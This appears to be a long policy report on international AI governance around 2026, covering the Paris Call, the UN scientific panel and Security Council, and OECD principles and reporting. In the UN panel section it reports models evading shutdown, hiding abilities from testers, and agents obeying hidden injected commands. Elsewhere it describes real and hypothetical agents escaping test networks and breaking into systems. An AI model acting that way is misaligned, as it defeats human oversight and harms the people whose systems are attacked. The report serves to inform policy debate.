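By November 2026, safety was back in the title of an international AI declaration, though not one from a regular summit. President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris to launch the joint declaration, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It describes advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),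 aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and keep a way to interrupt their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm.

Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the meeting online and called international cooperation indispensable, but her government did not sign the declaration. Its chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said Japan did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to Elbalad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Less than three weeks later, Japan published its own draft penalties, which shows that a government may decline to sign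 a declaration and still pursue regulation at home.

### What's in an institute's name

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and announced that it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That order imposes no duties on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

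An institute's funding and independence matter more for frontier risks than its name. The renamed British institute still tests the most powerful models before release, and the government promised it another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It has had no permanent director since its last one resigned after a few months, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing some of its safety reports. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* reports that a White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This could bring the centre more influence and money, but could also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that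 embarrasses the president or a favoured company.

### Did the democracies retreat?

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), published by the legal site Lawfare in August 2025, is the best-known argument that democratic governments now give safety less priority. Kraus observes that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, did not use the word "safety" in its statement on AI that summer. Two years earlier, its code of conduct had asked developers to test for biological threats. As further evidence, Kraus cites the Paris summit, the renaming of AI safety institutes and the European Commission's withdrawal of a planned law on AI liability. He attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, but also to lobbying, competition with China and growing evidence that AI was profitable.

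France's change of position supports his view that Trump was not the only cause. France first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, to argue for self-regulation instead. Between the two, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that the Act could kill the company.

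Kraus is persuasive about what leaders were saying but less so about the law. He counts the Japanese and South Korean acts as signs of retreat, yet neither country had a general AI statute before, and South Korea's act created duties for large models. The EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect the month his article appeared. Kraus acknowledges that some safety work continued, but calls it "increasingly the exception". Politicians had stopped talking about danger just as some laws from the earlier, more worried period were coming into force.

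The events of September 2026 make the argument look dated for several governments. After the break-ins, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing before release. Within about two months, Britain was discussing new legal duties, Japan had drafted penalties, and France was hosting a meeting on AI safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the resulting Paris Call. Mistral would have been very unlikely to sign such a call in 2023.

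Kraus's description still fits the US government fairly well. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, while Trump's administration now only invites them to cooperate. Even so, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the June order as a large change from the administration's earlier position. Elsewhere, governments have changed their plans faster than their laws. Britain has not introduced a frontier AI bill, Japan's proposed penalties await a vote, and the French safety centre CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked enforcement power. If a few quiet months pass before those bills reach a vote, the companies' objections may well look stronger again.

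### Why governments say they can have both

Ministers mostly argue that safety makes people willing to use AI. The Commons committee estimates that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people and businesses trust it enough to adopt it. Unsafe AI can also damage the economy directly. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites to protect themselves after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, HM Treasury used the same reasoning in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which ties the economic gains from AI to the resilience of infrastructure and public services. The committee even hopes Britain can turn testing into an export industry.

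This argument is convincing for a country as a whole but less so for a single developer. Customers who hear that AI agents have hacked a hospital will probably become wary of all agents, including those from careful developers. The careless developer bears only part of the resulting loss but keeps all the revenue from releasing early. So safety and innovation may be compatible over ten years even if a company, or a minister facing an election next spring, gains by neglecting one of them this year.

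Governments also have to choose between safety and innovation when they set deadlines and decide which companies have which duties. The EU delayed its August deadline for high-risk systems, so companies did not have to guess how to comply before the technical standards were ready, but job applicants went without those protections for another 16 months. South Korea made a similar choice with its year of guidance. Japan's working group was reluctant to give companies that build on someone else's model the same duties as its developer. This protects small firms but relies on the developer having foreseen what they would do with the model.

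The hardest choice comes when a model is ready for release but the evidence about its safety is unclear. Teo compared AI policy to deciding how far apart aircraft must be on a runway. Passengers would avoid an airport with frequent crashes, so safety and traffic go together up to a point. Beyond that point, longer gaps between landings mean fewer flights. Aviation authorities set the distance after long research, testing and simulation, but governments do not yet have comparable evidence for frontier models.

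## What the United Nations does on AI

A country with no frontier developers can set rules for the AI its people use, but it has no authority over how American and Chinese companies train and test their models. At the UN, such a country can at least raise the matter directly with the United States and China. So far the UN has produced resolutions, a scientific report and several high-level meetings on AI, none of which binds developers. The Security Council could impose duties on states, but the United States could veto them.

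### What each part of the UN can do

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical coding agent, escaped its test network and broke into government computers in 30 countries. The General Assembly, where each of the UN's 193 members has one vote, could call on all governments to require testing. Its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so the developer's home government could ignore this one. The Assembly can also create UN bodies and adopt treaties for states to join. In December 2024 it adopted a convention on cybercrime, five years after ordering work on it to begin. That convention mainly deals with people who break into computers on purpose, so it would be of little use against an agent that nobody had told to break in.

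The Security Council has 15 members and can bind every state. In 2004 it required all governments to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could likewise order governments to report incidents like Heron's, or to make developers keep an off switch. But such a resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. If Heron's developer were American or Chinese, its home government could block any order it disliked.

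The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff. He can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention, gather experts and propose new institutions, but he cannot give orders to a government. António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026, could ask Heron's developer for its logs, but the developer could refuse.

Specialised agencies, which are separate organisations linked to the UN, write technical standards and guidance. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates radio frequencies and telecoms networks, could draft a standard for how AI agents identify themselves online. That would help the 30 governments work out who had attacked them, but such standards are usually voluntary until a government or a large customer requires them. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, has had a recommendation on the ethics of AI since 2021. The International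 Civil Aviation Organization has a stronger role in aviation, because its members must either follow its safety standards or declare where they depart from them, but no agency has an equivalent role for frontier models.

### How the present bodies came about

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted the resolution, which encouraged governments to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese draft about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The United States and China supported each other's texts, which was easier because neither text imposed duties on developers.

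Guterres had meanwhile appointed an advisory body of outside experts, which published its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report's recommendations included a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN. The experts did not yet want an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, though they thought governments might need one if the risks grew. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the present scientific panel directly to the experts' recommendation.

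Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue on 22 September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. Settling the terms took another eleven months. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established both bodies and provided for one dialogue a year instead of two. The Assembly adopted it without a vote. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed the agreement as a substantive step at a time when governments seldom agree, although adoption without a vote shows only that no government insisted on one.

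### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picked them from more than 2,600 candidates and the General Assembly appointed them, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the rules do not exclude people who work for AI companies. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

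The Panel's job is to summarise existing research in an annual report, with shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. It may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution gives it no power to demand documents from a company or to test a model. The Panel must also exclude military AI from its work. This boundary is awkward for frontier models, because the same model could help either a criminal or an army attack a power grid.

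The agreement of August 2025 proved weak when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert, whom its representative linked to a state-owned bank. The American objection reduced the Panel's political support, but the Panel went ahead with two American members and so kept its access to American scientists.

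### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, about three months after its first meeting. The report's main finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that researchers wrote to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The Panel also cites a study that found leading models could complete certain software tasks of increasing length, with the length doubling every four to seven months.

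Tests of danger are weaker than tests of ability. Developers design most safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can recognise when they are being tested. A model that can also deceive its testers might hide a dangerous ability until after release, and the Panel says that safety evaluations remain open to such manipulation. The Panel wants evaluators to judge the whole system that people will use, including its tools and surroundings, because a test of the model alone can miss what an agent might do with a password or a web browser.

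The Panel writes that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It reports that some models have broken their safety instructions in laboratory experiments to avoid being shut down. It adds that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will obey instructions, which is true but a weak point by itself, since engineers cannot give an absolute guarantee for an aircraft either. The evidence on how often agents fail is more worrying. In one study, attackers hid commands in documents and code that widely used AI coding agents were reading, and the agents carried out malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

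Most governments depend on AI systems they can neither build nor inspect. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. The Panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text. A model could therefore pass a careful safety test in English and still be dangerous in a clinic that uses one of these languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

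The report covers much more than frontier risks. It cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The Panel also compares US data, which show a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data, which show almost no effect. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That is plausible, but the two studies looked at different groups of workers, which may explain some of the contrast.

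The Panel says it cannot determine how far AI raises the risk that a private group will deliberately start a pandemic, though studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise required. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence about which of them work, so legislators cannot learn from its report whether audits prevent accidents.

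Parts of the report also show how quickly the members wrote it. In one passage they write that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections in documented cases, but in a later case study they note that experts dispute whether AI interference explains recent examples. The members broadly agreed with the report, but none had to endorse every sentence. In the UN's press release, the co-chairs went further than the text agreed with their colleagues. Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026), which is her own judgement rather than a finding of 40 scientists.

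The report was published less than two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it does not cover the incident that most changed the political debate. The Panel can issue a brief on such an event, but its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027.

### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners may take part. The Panel presents its report, ministers speak, and participants discuss particular subjects. The co-chairs then write their own summary, so governments do not have to negotiate it line by line and are not committed to anything in it.

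Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects the Assembly listed for the Dialogue. The others include gaps in capacity between rich and poor countries, human rights, open models and making national rules compatible. Compatible rules could matter a great deal to frontier developers. If 40 countries each required a different test before release, a developer could reasonably complain about the cost. A shared test would remove much of that cost without weakening the standard.

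The second Dialogue will be in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

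France called a Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September 2026, during the week when national leaders gather in New York, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Bengio was to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The speakers included the head of the company whose agents had carried out the summer's best-known attack and a co-founder of the company they had attacked.

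Bengio told the members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", Arab News reported. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. This was his own view; the Panel he co-chairs has not recommended licences, and its mandate does not allow it to.

Altman asked for less. According to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), he said that AI had reached a turning point that called for extraordinary caution, and that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. He wanted governments that answer to voters to shape those decisions, and rival countries to cooperate as they had over earlier technologies. These positions are hard to disagree with, and a government could not tell from them which law OpenAI would accept.

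Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the Council for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. The ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would be the easiest to agree on, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. But that treaty has no inspectors, and a promise not to misuse AI would have the same weakness. The Council's 2004 resolution on terrorists and weapons is a better precedent. A similar resolution could require every government to make its developers test whether an AI model helps people build a biological weapon.

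The governments replied with familiar positions. Barrot called for an international framework to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for stronger regulation, emergency arrangements and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected a global regulator.

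China's answer sounds closer to the safety-first approach than the American one, but Fu risked little by giving it. His government knew that the United States would resist any global regulator, and Chinese law does not yet require developers to guard against loss of control. A specific proposal that also applied to Chinese companies, such as a duty to report an AI agent's escape within three days, would be a better test of China's position.

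Kratsios argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand. Guterres had said nearly the same thing in July, when he released the Panel's report: "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." He urged leaders to use the Panel's evidence and act together without delay, whereas Kratsios wanted each country to build its own expertise first. They agree that governments know too little about frontier AI, but disagree about whether governments can learn fast enough separately and whether they should wait to act until they have.

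The Council was holding a briefing, at which invited experts and members give their views, so none of the speeches created a duty for anyone. To bind states, it would have had to pass a resolution.

### How the Council's debate has changed

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not leave AI to private companies. Altman's message three years later was similar, though his company had become much more powerful by then.

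Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, chaired the next meeting in December 2024. It had nineteen speakers and lasted a little over two hours, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). South Korea held a three-hour open debate in September 2025, and an automatic transcript is available as the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). None of the three meetings produced a resolution on AI.

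The main change by 2026 was that the evidence for action had grown stronger, because members could now point to actual incidents. In 2023 a diplomat could describe loss of control only as a future possibility. The Council's 2026 meeting took place after agents had broken into companies, and on the day Australia's prime minister spoke about an intrusion into a government website. The American position had also changed, which made the most important vote harder to win. A US secretary of state chose to chair the 2024 meeting, but the 2026 delegation came to oppose global regulation.

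The next day Donald Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, with AI on the agenda. Officials had already discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. This resembles the incident reporting that Amodei asked the Council for, but Australia would learn of incidents through it only if one of the two governments chose to share the information.

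### What near-universal membership is worth

The best argument for working through the UN is that frontier models affect countries that no other forum includes. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. People in these countries use the same models and can suffer from the same failures, and they know things that the developers don't. For example, a Tigrinya speaker is far more likely than a tester in California to notice that a medical translation recommends insecticide.

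Wide membership also changes what the organisation works on. In February, Uruguay's representative, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, asked that developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI's future. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. These are reasonable demands, but a government that mainly wants more access to AI might well oppose rules that delay or restrict it. The Panel explains that open-weight models, for example, let developers in poorer countries adapt a capable system to local farming or health care, though the models' makers can do little about misuse after release. A majority of the Assembly could well support strict testing of closed American models but reject any limit on publishing weights.

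The most common complaint is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center argues that the UN designed many of its procedures in the age of the telegram, and that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. The Panel's history supports the complaint about speed, since more than 21 months passed between the decision to create it and its first report. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months, it would have grown by a factor of between 8 and 40 in that time.

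Governments could reduce the delays if they wanted to. Most of the delay came from negotiating the Panel's terms and choosing its members, and the Panel then wrote its report in about three months. Its lack of access to the laboratories would be harder to fix. Its task is much the same as that of the UN's climate panel, which also summarises research without prescribing policy. But climate scientists publish most of what they know, and anyone can measure sea temperatures. Much of the important evidence about frontier AI is in a few companies' unpublished tests, records of internal use and reports of near misses.

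The UN is also limited by money and staff. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel from existing resources, and it invited donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, have contributed. This funding may be enough for a good annual review of published research. It would not pay for a team able to test frontier models, and any proposal to create one at the UN would also face American opposition.

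The UN could still help governments share evidence of AI incidents without a Security Council vote or access to any laboratory. Governments whose computers an AI agent has attacked already hold some of the evidence, and they can share it without the developer's permission. OpenAI told Australia about the June intrusion months later, in a message to a general email address, 444 reported. The UN already keeps a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. It could extend the directory to AI incidents and add a simple form for reporting what an agent did and whose it was. This would not stop a reckless developer from releasing a model, but the next government to suffer a break-in might hear about it within days, and the other 192 member states could check their own systems.

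## What the OECD does on AI

The OECD has only 38 members, but it has studied AI policy since 2016 and has the staff to do so in detail. It publishes principles, statistics and a database of national policies, and it runs a scheme in which developers describe how they manage risks. Legislators have used its definition of an AI system.

### How the OECD influences governments

The OECD Council can adopt a Decision, which is legally binding on every member that does not abstain. For AI, it chose a weaker instrument, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which adhering governments should do their best to carry out. A Decision on frontier models might achieve little more, because the United States, where most frontier developers are based, could abstain.

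Much of the OECD's influence comes from saving governments work. A small ministry drafting its first AI law can use a definition that dozens of governments have already negotiated, look up how other countries handled the same question, and ask their officials what went wrong. By March 2024 the OECD's policy database covered more than 1,000 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, according to its submission to the UN's advisory body on AI (OECD, 2024). The OECD surveys governments every six months to keep the database current.

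The OECD also puts some pressure on governments that fall behind by comparing countries. The OECD.AI Index assesses how far they have carried out the Recommendation. A separate toolkit helps officials find gaps in their own policies and is not meant to rank countries, according to *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 OECD post about its work in Southeast Asia. An index may embarrass a minister into publishing an AI strategy, but it is an imprecise tool for promoting frontier safety, since a country could make good progress on research funding and training while having no rule on frontier models.

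### The AI Principles

The Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, which the Council adopted in May 2019 as the first standard on AI agreed between governments. Five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. Under five further recommendations, governments should invest in research, build up data and computing infrastructure, adapt their regulation, prepare workers and cooperate internationally.

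Under the safety principle, an AI system should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks at any stage of its life, including under foreseeable misuse. Those stages include testing, so the principle would apply even before sale to Heron, the hypothetical coding agent that broke into unrelated machines in three of 1,000 test jobs. But the Council did not define "unreasonable" or say who decides, so Heron's developer and its critics could both cite the principle in a dispute over its release.

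The Council revised the text in May 2024, after generative AI had come into wide use. It added references to misinformation, intentional and unintentional misuse, and environmental sustainability. The most important change for loss of control is a new provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The AI Kill Switch Act would require something similar in the United States, but the OECD calls for these mechanisms only "as appropriate".

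By December 2023 eight countries outside the OECD had adhered to the Principles, according to the OECD's (2024) report to its Council: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. In February 2026 Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, put the total number of adherents at 50 countries, according to Digital Watch. China is not among them, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. China has therefore accepted much of the language, but not the OECD's reviews of how well governments apply it.

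### A definition that entered national law

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Those outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions. In November 2023 the Council added "content" to the list to make clear that the definition covers models that write text or make pictures. The Council also recognised that a system's objectives can be implicit.

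The EU's AI Act defines AI in almost the same words as the OECD, and California's SB 53 follows that wording closely. Cormann also credits the OECD's definition with shaping American executive orders. A company that sells in both the EU and California still faces two different sets of duties, but both laws start from nearly the same definition of AI. A spam filter and Heron both meet that definition, so it doesn't help with the harder question of which models are dangerous. Legislators had to find their thresholds for computing power and revenue elsewhere.

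### Between safety and growth

The Principles combine the two approaches to frontier regulation. In the preamble, the Council calls for policy that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". It wants governments to let developers test systems in controlled environments and to adapt their rules to encourage competition. It also wants developers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to keep records that allow others to investigate its outputs. The Council describes the principles as complementary and does not rank them.

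The OECD AI Principles leave open who bears the burden of proof on safety. A government could claim to follow them whether it required proof of safety before release or relied on lawsuits afterwards. This breadth probably explains why both the EU's members and the United States could adhere. It also means we can infer very little from a country's adherence about what it will do when the evidence on a model is unclear.

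Cormann went somewhat further than the text in New Delhi, where he said, "Occasionally we should actually pause", so that people have time to test and audit systems and share information. He did not say what finding should trigger a pause or who should order it. His deputy, Yasushi Masaki, has stressed the commercial side, saying that companies which share their safety practices will help AI spread through the economy, according to the OECD (2026).

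### How developers report under the Hiroshima code

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include assessing risks and sharing information about incidents. Since the code is voluntary, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations that chose to follow it actually did, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. The OECD launched a questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025.

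To take part, an organisation must be based in an eligible jurisdiction. This need not be an OECD member, since the Indian company Infosys has taken part. The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The first version of the questionnaire had seven sections, from how the organisation identifies risks to its work for the public good. A few questions needed only a yes or no, but most invited free text. Organisations are supposed to report again at least every 12 months.

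The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the checks. Staff confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true or the safeguards effective. The OECD then publishes the report in full. If an organisation gives false information or acts against its own report, the OECD can remove it from the list of participants, and the penalty would be losing its logo on the OECD's website. Somebody else would usually have to discover the falsehood first.

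On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form, which has separate questions for those who develop models, those who build applications on them and those who use them. It also covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026).

By 30 November the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice. Mistral, which had promised a report in May, had not yet appeared on the list, and no Chinese developer has taken part. The total is a poor measure of frontier AI coverage, because it includes reports from a Korean preparatory school and the company that runs the Paris metro.

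### What OpenAI's report tells a reader

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), among the fuller submissions, states that the company rates its models for several dangerous capabilities. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The company also names outside testers, including METR and the British and American safety institutes. More than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before launch.

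This is useful to a journalist or a regulator, who can later ask whether OpenAI kept to its own rules. But the answers mostly describe procedures. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, OpenAI answers "yes", with no number or example. It describes its tests at length but gives no failure rate for any safeguard, so a reader could not tell how often a model like Heron had broken out of its test network.

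OpenAI also wrote that it tested unreleased models in secure environments, with restricted access and logging, and that it monitored advanced agents in real time. Fifteen months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The description may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, but nobody outside the company could have judged from it whether the protections were strong enough, and the OECD had not tried to. OpenAI's next report did not appear until October 2026, nearly 18 months after the first, and by then the OECD had changed the form.

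Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers most questions by directing the reader to a section of the company's website. This avoids repetition, but the company can edit its website at any time, so a reader may be unable to find out what it claimed when it filed the report.

The reports are hard to compare when one developer writes several paragraphs and another supplies a link, although Cormann said they offered "a comparable view of developer practices" for the first time. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026), who reviewed the first round for the Brookings Institution, found that the flexible format had attracted a wide range of participants but made their reports harder to compare and left people unsure whom the reports were for. Based on what the organisations had written about themselves in the first round, the OECD (2025) concluded that many were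 developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

Companies could still gain from a common form. In a July 2026 guest post for the OECD, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues that conflicting national rules are a main obstacle to responsible use of AI. Salesforce would obviously benefit from fewer forms, but the complaint is reasonable. For now the framework does little to solve the problem, because taking part does not count as compliance with any other rules. If a national regulator accepted the same report and checked it, developers would save some work and the answers would be more useful.

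### Counting incidents from the news

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. It would be an incident if Heron entered a hospital's records. Its three intrusions on a sealed network would arguably be a hazard, so the OECD's terms cover a near miss that Heron's developer might not have to report under the FRONTIER Act.

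The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches news reports for incidents and hazards, and uses AI to summarise them. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry from August, reports that OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its work to other groups. This reorganisation is relevant to safety, but no AI system malfunctioned in it. The summary also mentions the earlier attack on Hugging Face. Anyone using the number of entries to count AI failures could therefore include a staffing decision, or count one attack several times.

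A count based on news reports also misses incidents that journalists have not heard about. Australia's prime minister, for example, did not speak publicly about the June intrusion into a government website until September. The count will tend to overrepresent famous companies and countries with a large press, and it can rise when nothing has become more dangerous. If 1,000 incidents happen every year, but newspapers report 100 one year and 200 the next, the recorded total doubles. The monitor is therefore useful for finding examples of what can go wrong, but unreliable for estimating how often it does.

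Reports from developers and governments would fill some of the gaps. In 2025 the OECD published a common format for these reports, with 29 items, so that officials in different countries record the same facts about an event. Without a common format, regulators in Seoul and Sacramento could describe the same agent's break-ins so differently that neither would notice the connection. The format does not oblige anyone to report. Cormann hopes it could eventually support an international response centre, to which developers could report in good faith without fear of penalties.

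### Better tests and wider membership

On 31 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, the OECD published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a proposal for improving AI tests. Lee Tiedrich, a professor and consultant, wrote the paper, which does not represent the OECD's official view. She argues that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world, because models get inflated scores or because test conditions differ too much from actual use. Better evaluations would help governments decide faster and make customers more willing to trust AI, and could also reduce the cost of running it.

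Tiedrich accepts that some countries would make such tests mandatory and others would leave them voluntary, so her proposal could appeal to both sides of the argument over regulation. But better testing cannot determine how many intrusions by a model like Heron are too many.

The OECD also works with non-member countries through the Global Partnership on AI. France and Canada began the partnership as a separate group of governments and experts, and the OECD provided its secretariat. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work under the partnership's name. The merger matters most for India, which belongs to the partnership but not to the OECD. According to the OECD, ministers have since given priority to tracking national policies, collecting data on computing capacity and investment, studying AI agents and widening participation in the Hiroshima reports, none of which requires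 them to agree on binding rules.

### Speed and cohesion against reach

The OECD can work quickly by the standards of international organisations. In May 2018 one of its committees agreed to convene experts on AI. More than 50 experts met four times over the following winter, and the Council adopted the Principles a year after the committee's decision. In 2023 the Council approved the new definition of AI about three weeks after the committee did. The UN's scientific panel took much longer to produce its first report, partly because the UN has to consult more governments than the OECD does, and they differ more from one another.

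The EU and the United States take opposite sides on frontier regulation, which limits what the OECD's members can agree on. The two agreed in 2023 on what an AI system is, but it would be harder for them to agree on a number for the acceptable risk of losing control of one. The OECD's members would probably find it easier to agree on how to measure that risk and let each government set its own limit.

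China's absence is a serious gap, because failures of Chinese models can also affect OECD countries. But a standard that all OECD members enforced would cover most of today's frontier AI. In the near future, the American position is a bigger obstacle to the OECD than China's.

The OECD has a complaints system that few people mention in debates about frontier AI. Its guidelines for multinational companies cover harm from developing and selling technology, and 50 countries have a national contact point that helps settle disputes about the guidelines. A hospital that Heron had attacked could complain to a contact point without going to court. The contact point might arrange talks with the developer, but it could not order the developer to pay damages or withdraw the model. This process may help with a dispute over one customer's losses, but it would be far too slow and weak to deal with an agent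 that was still spreading.

### How the work fits with the UN's

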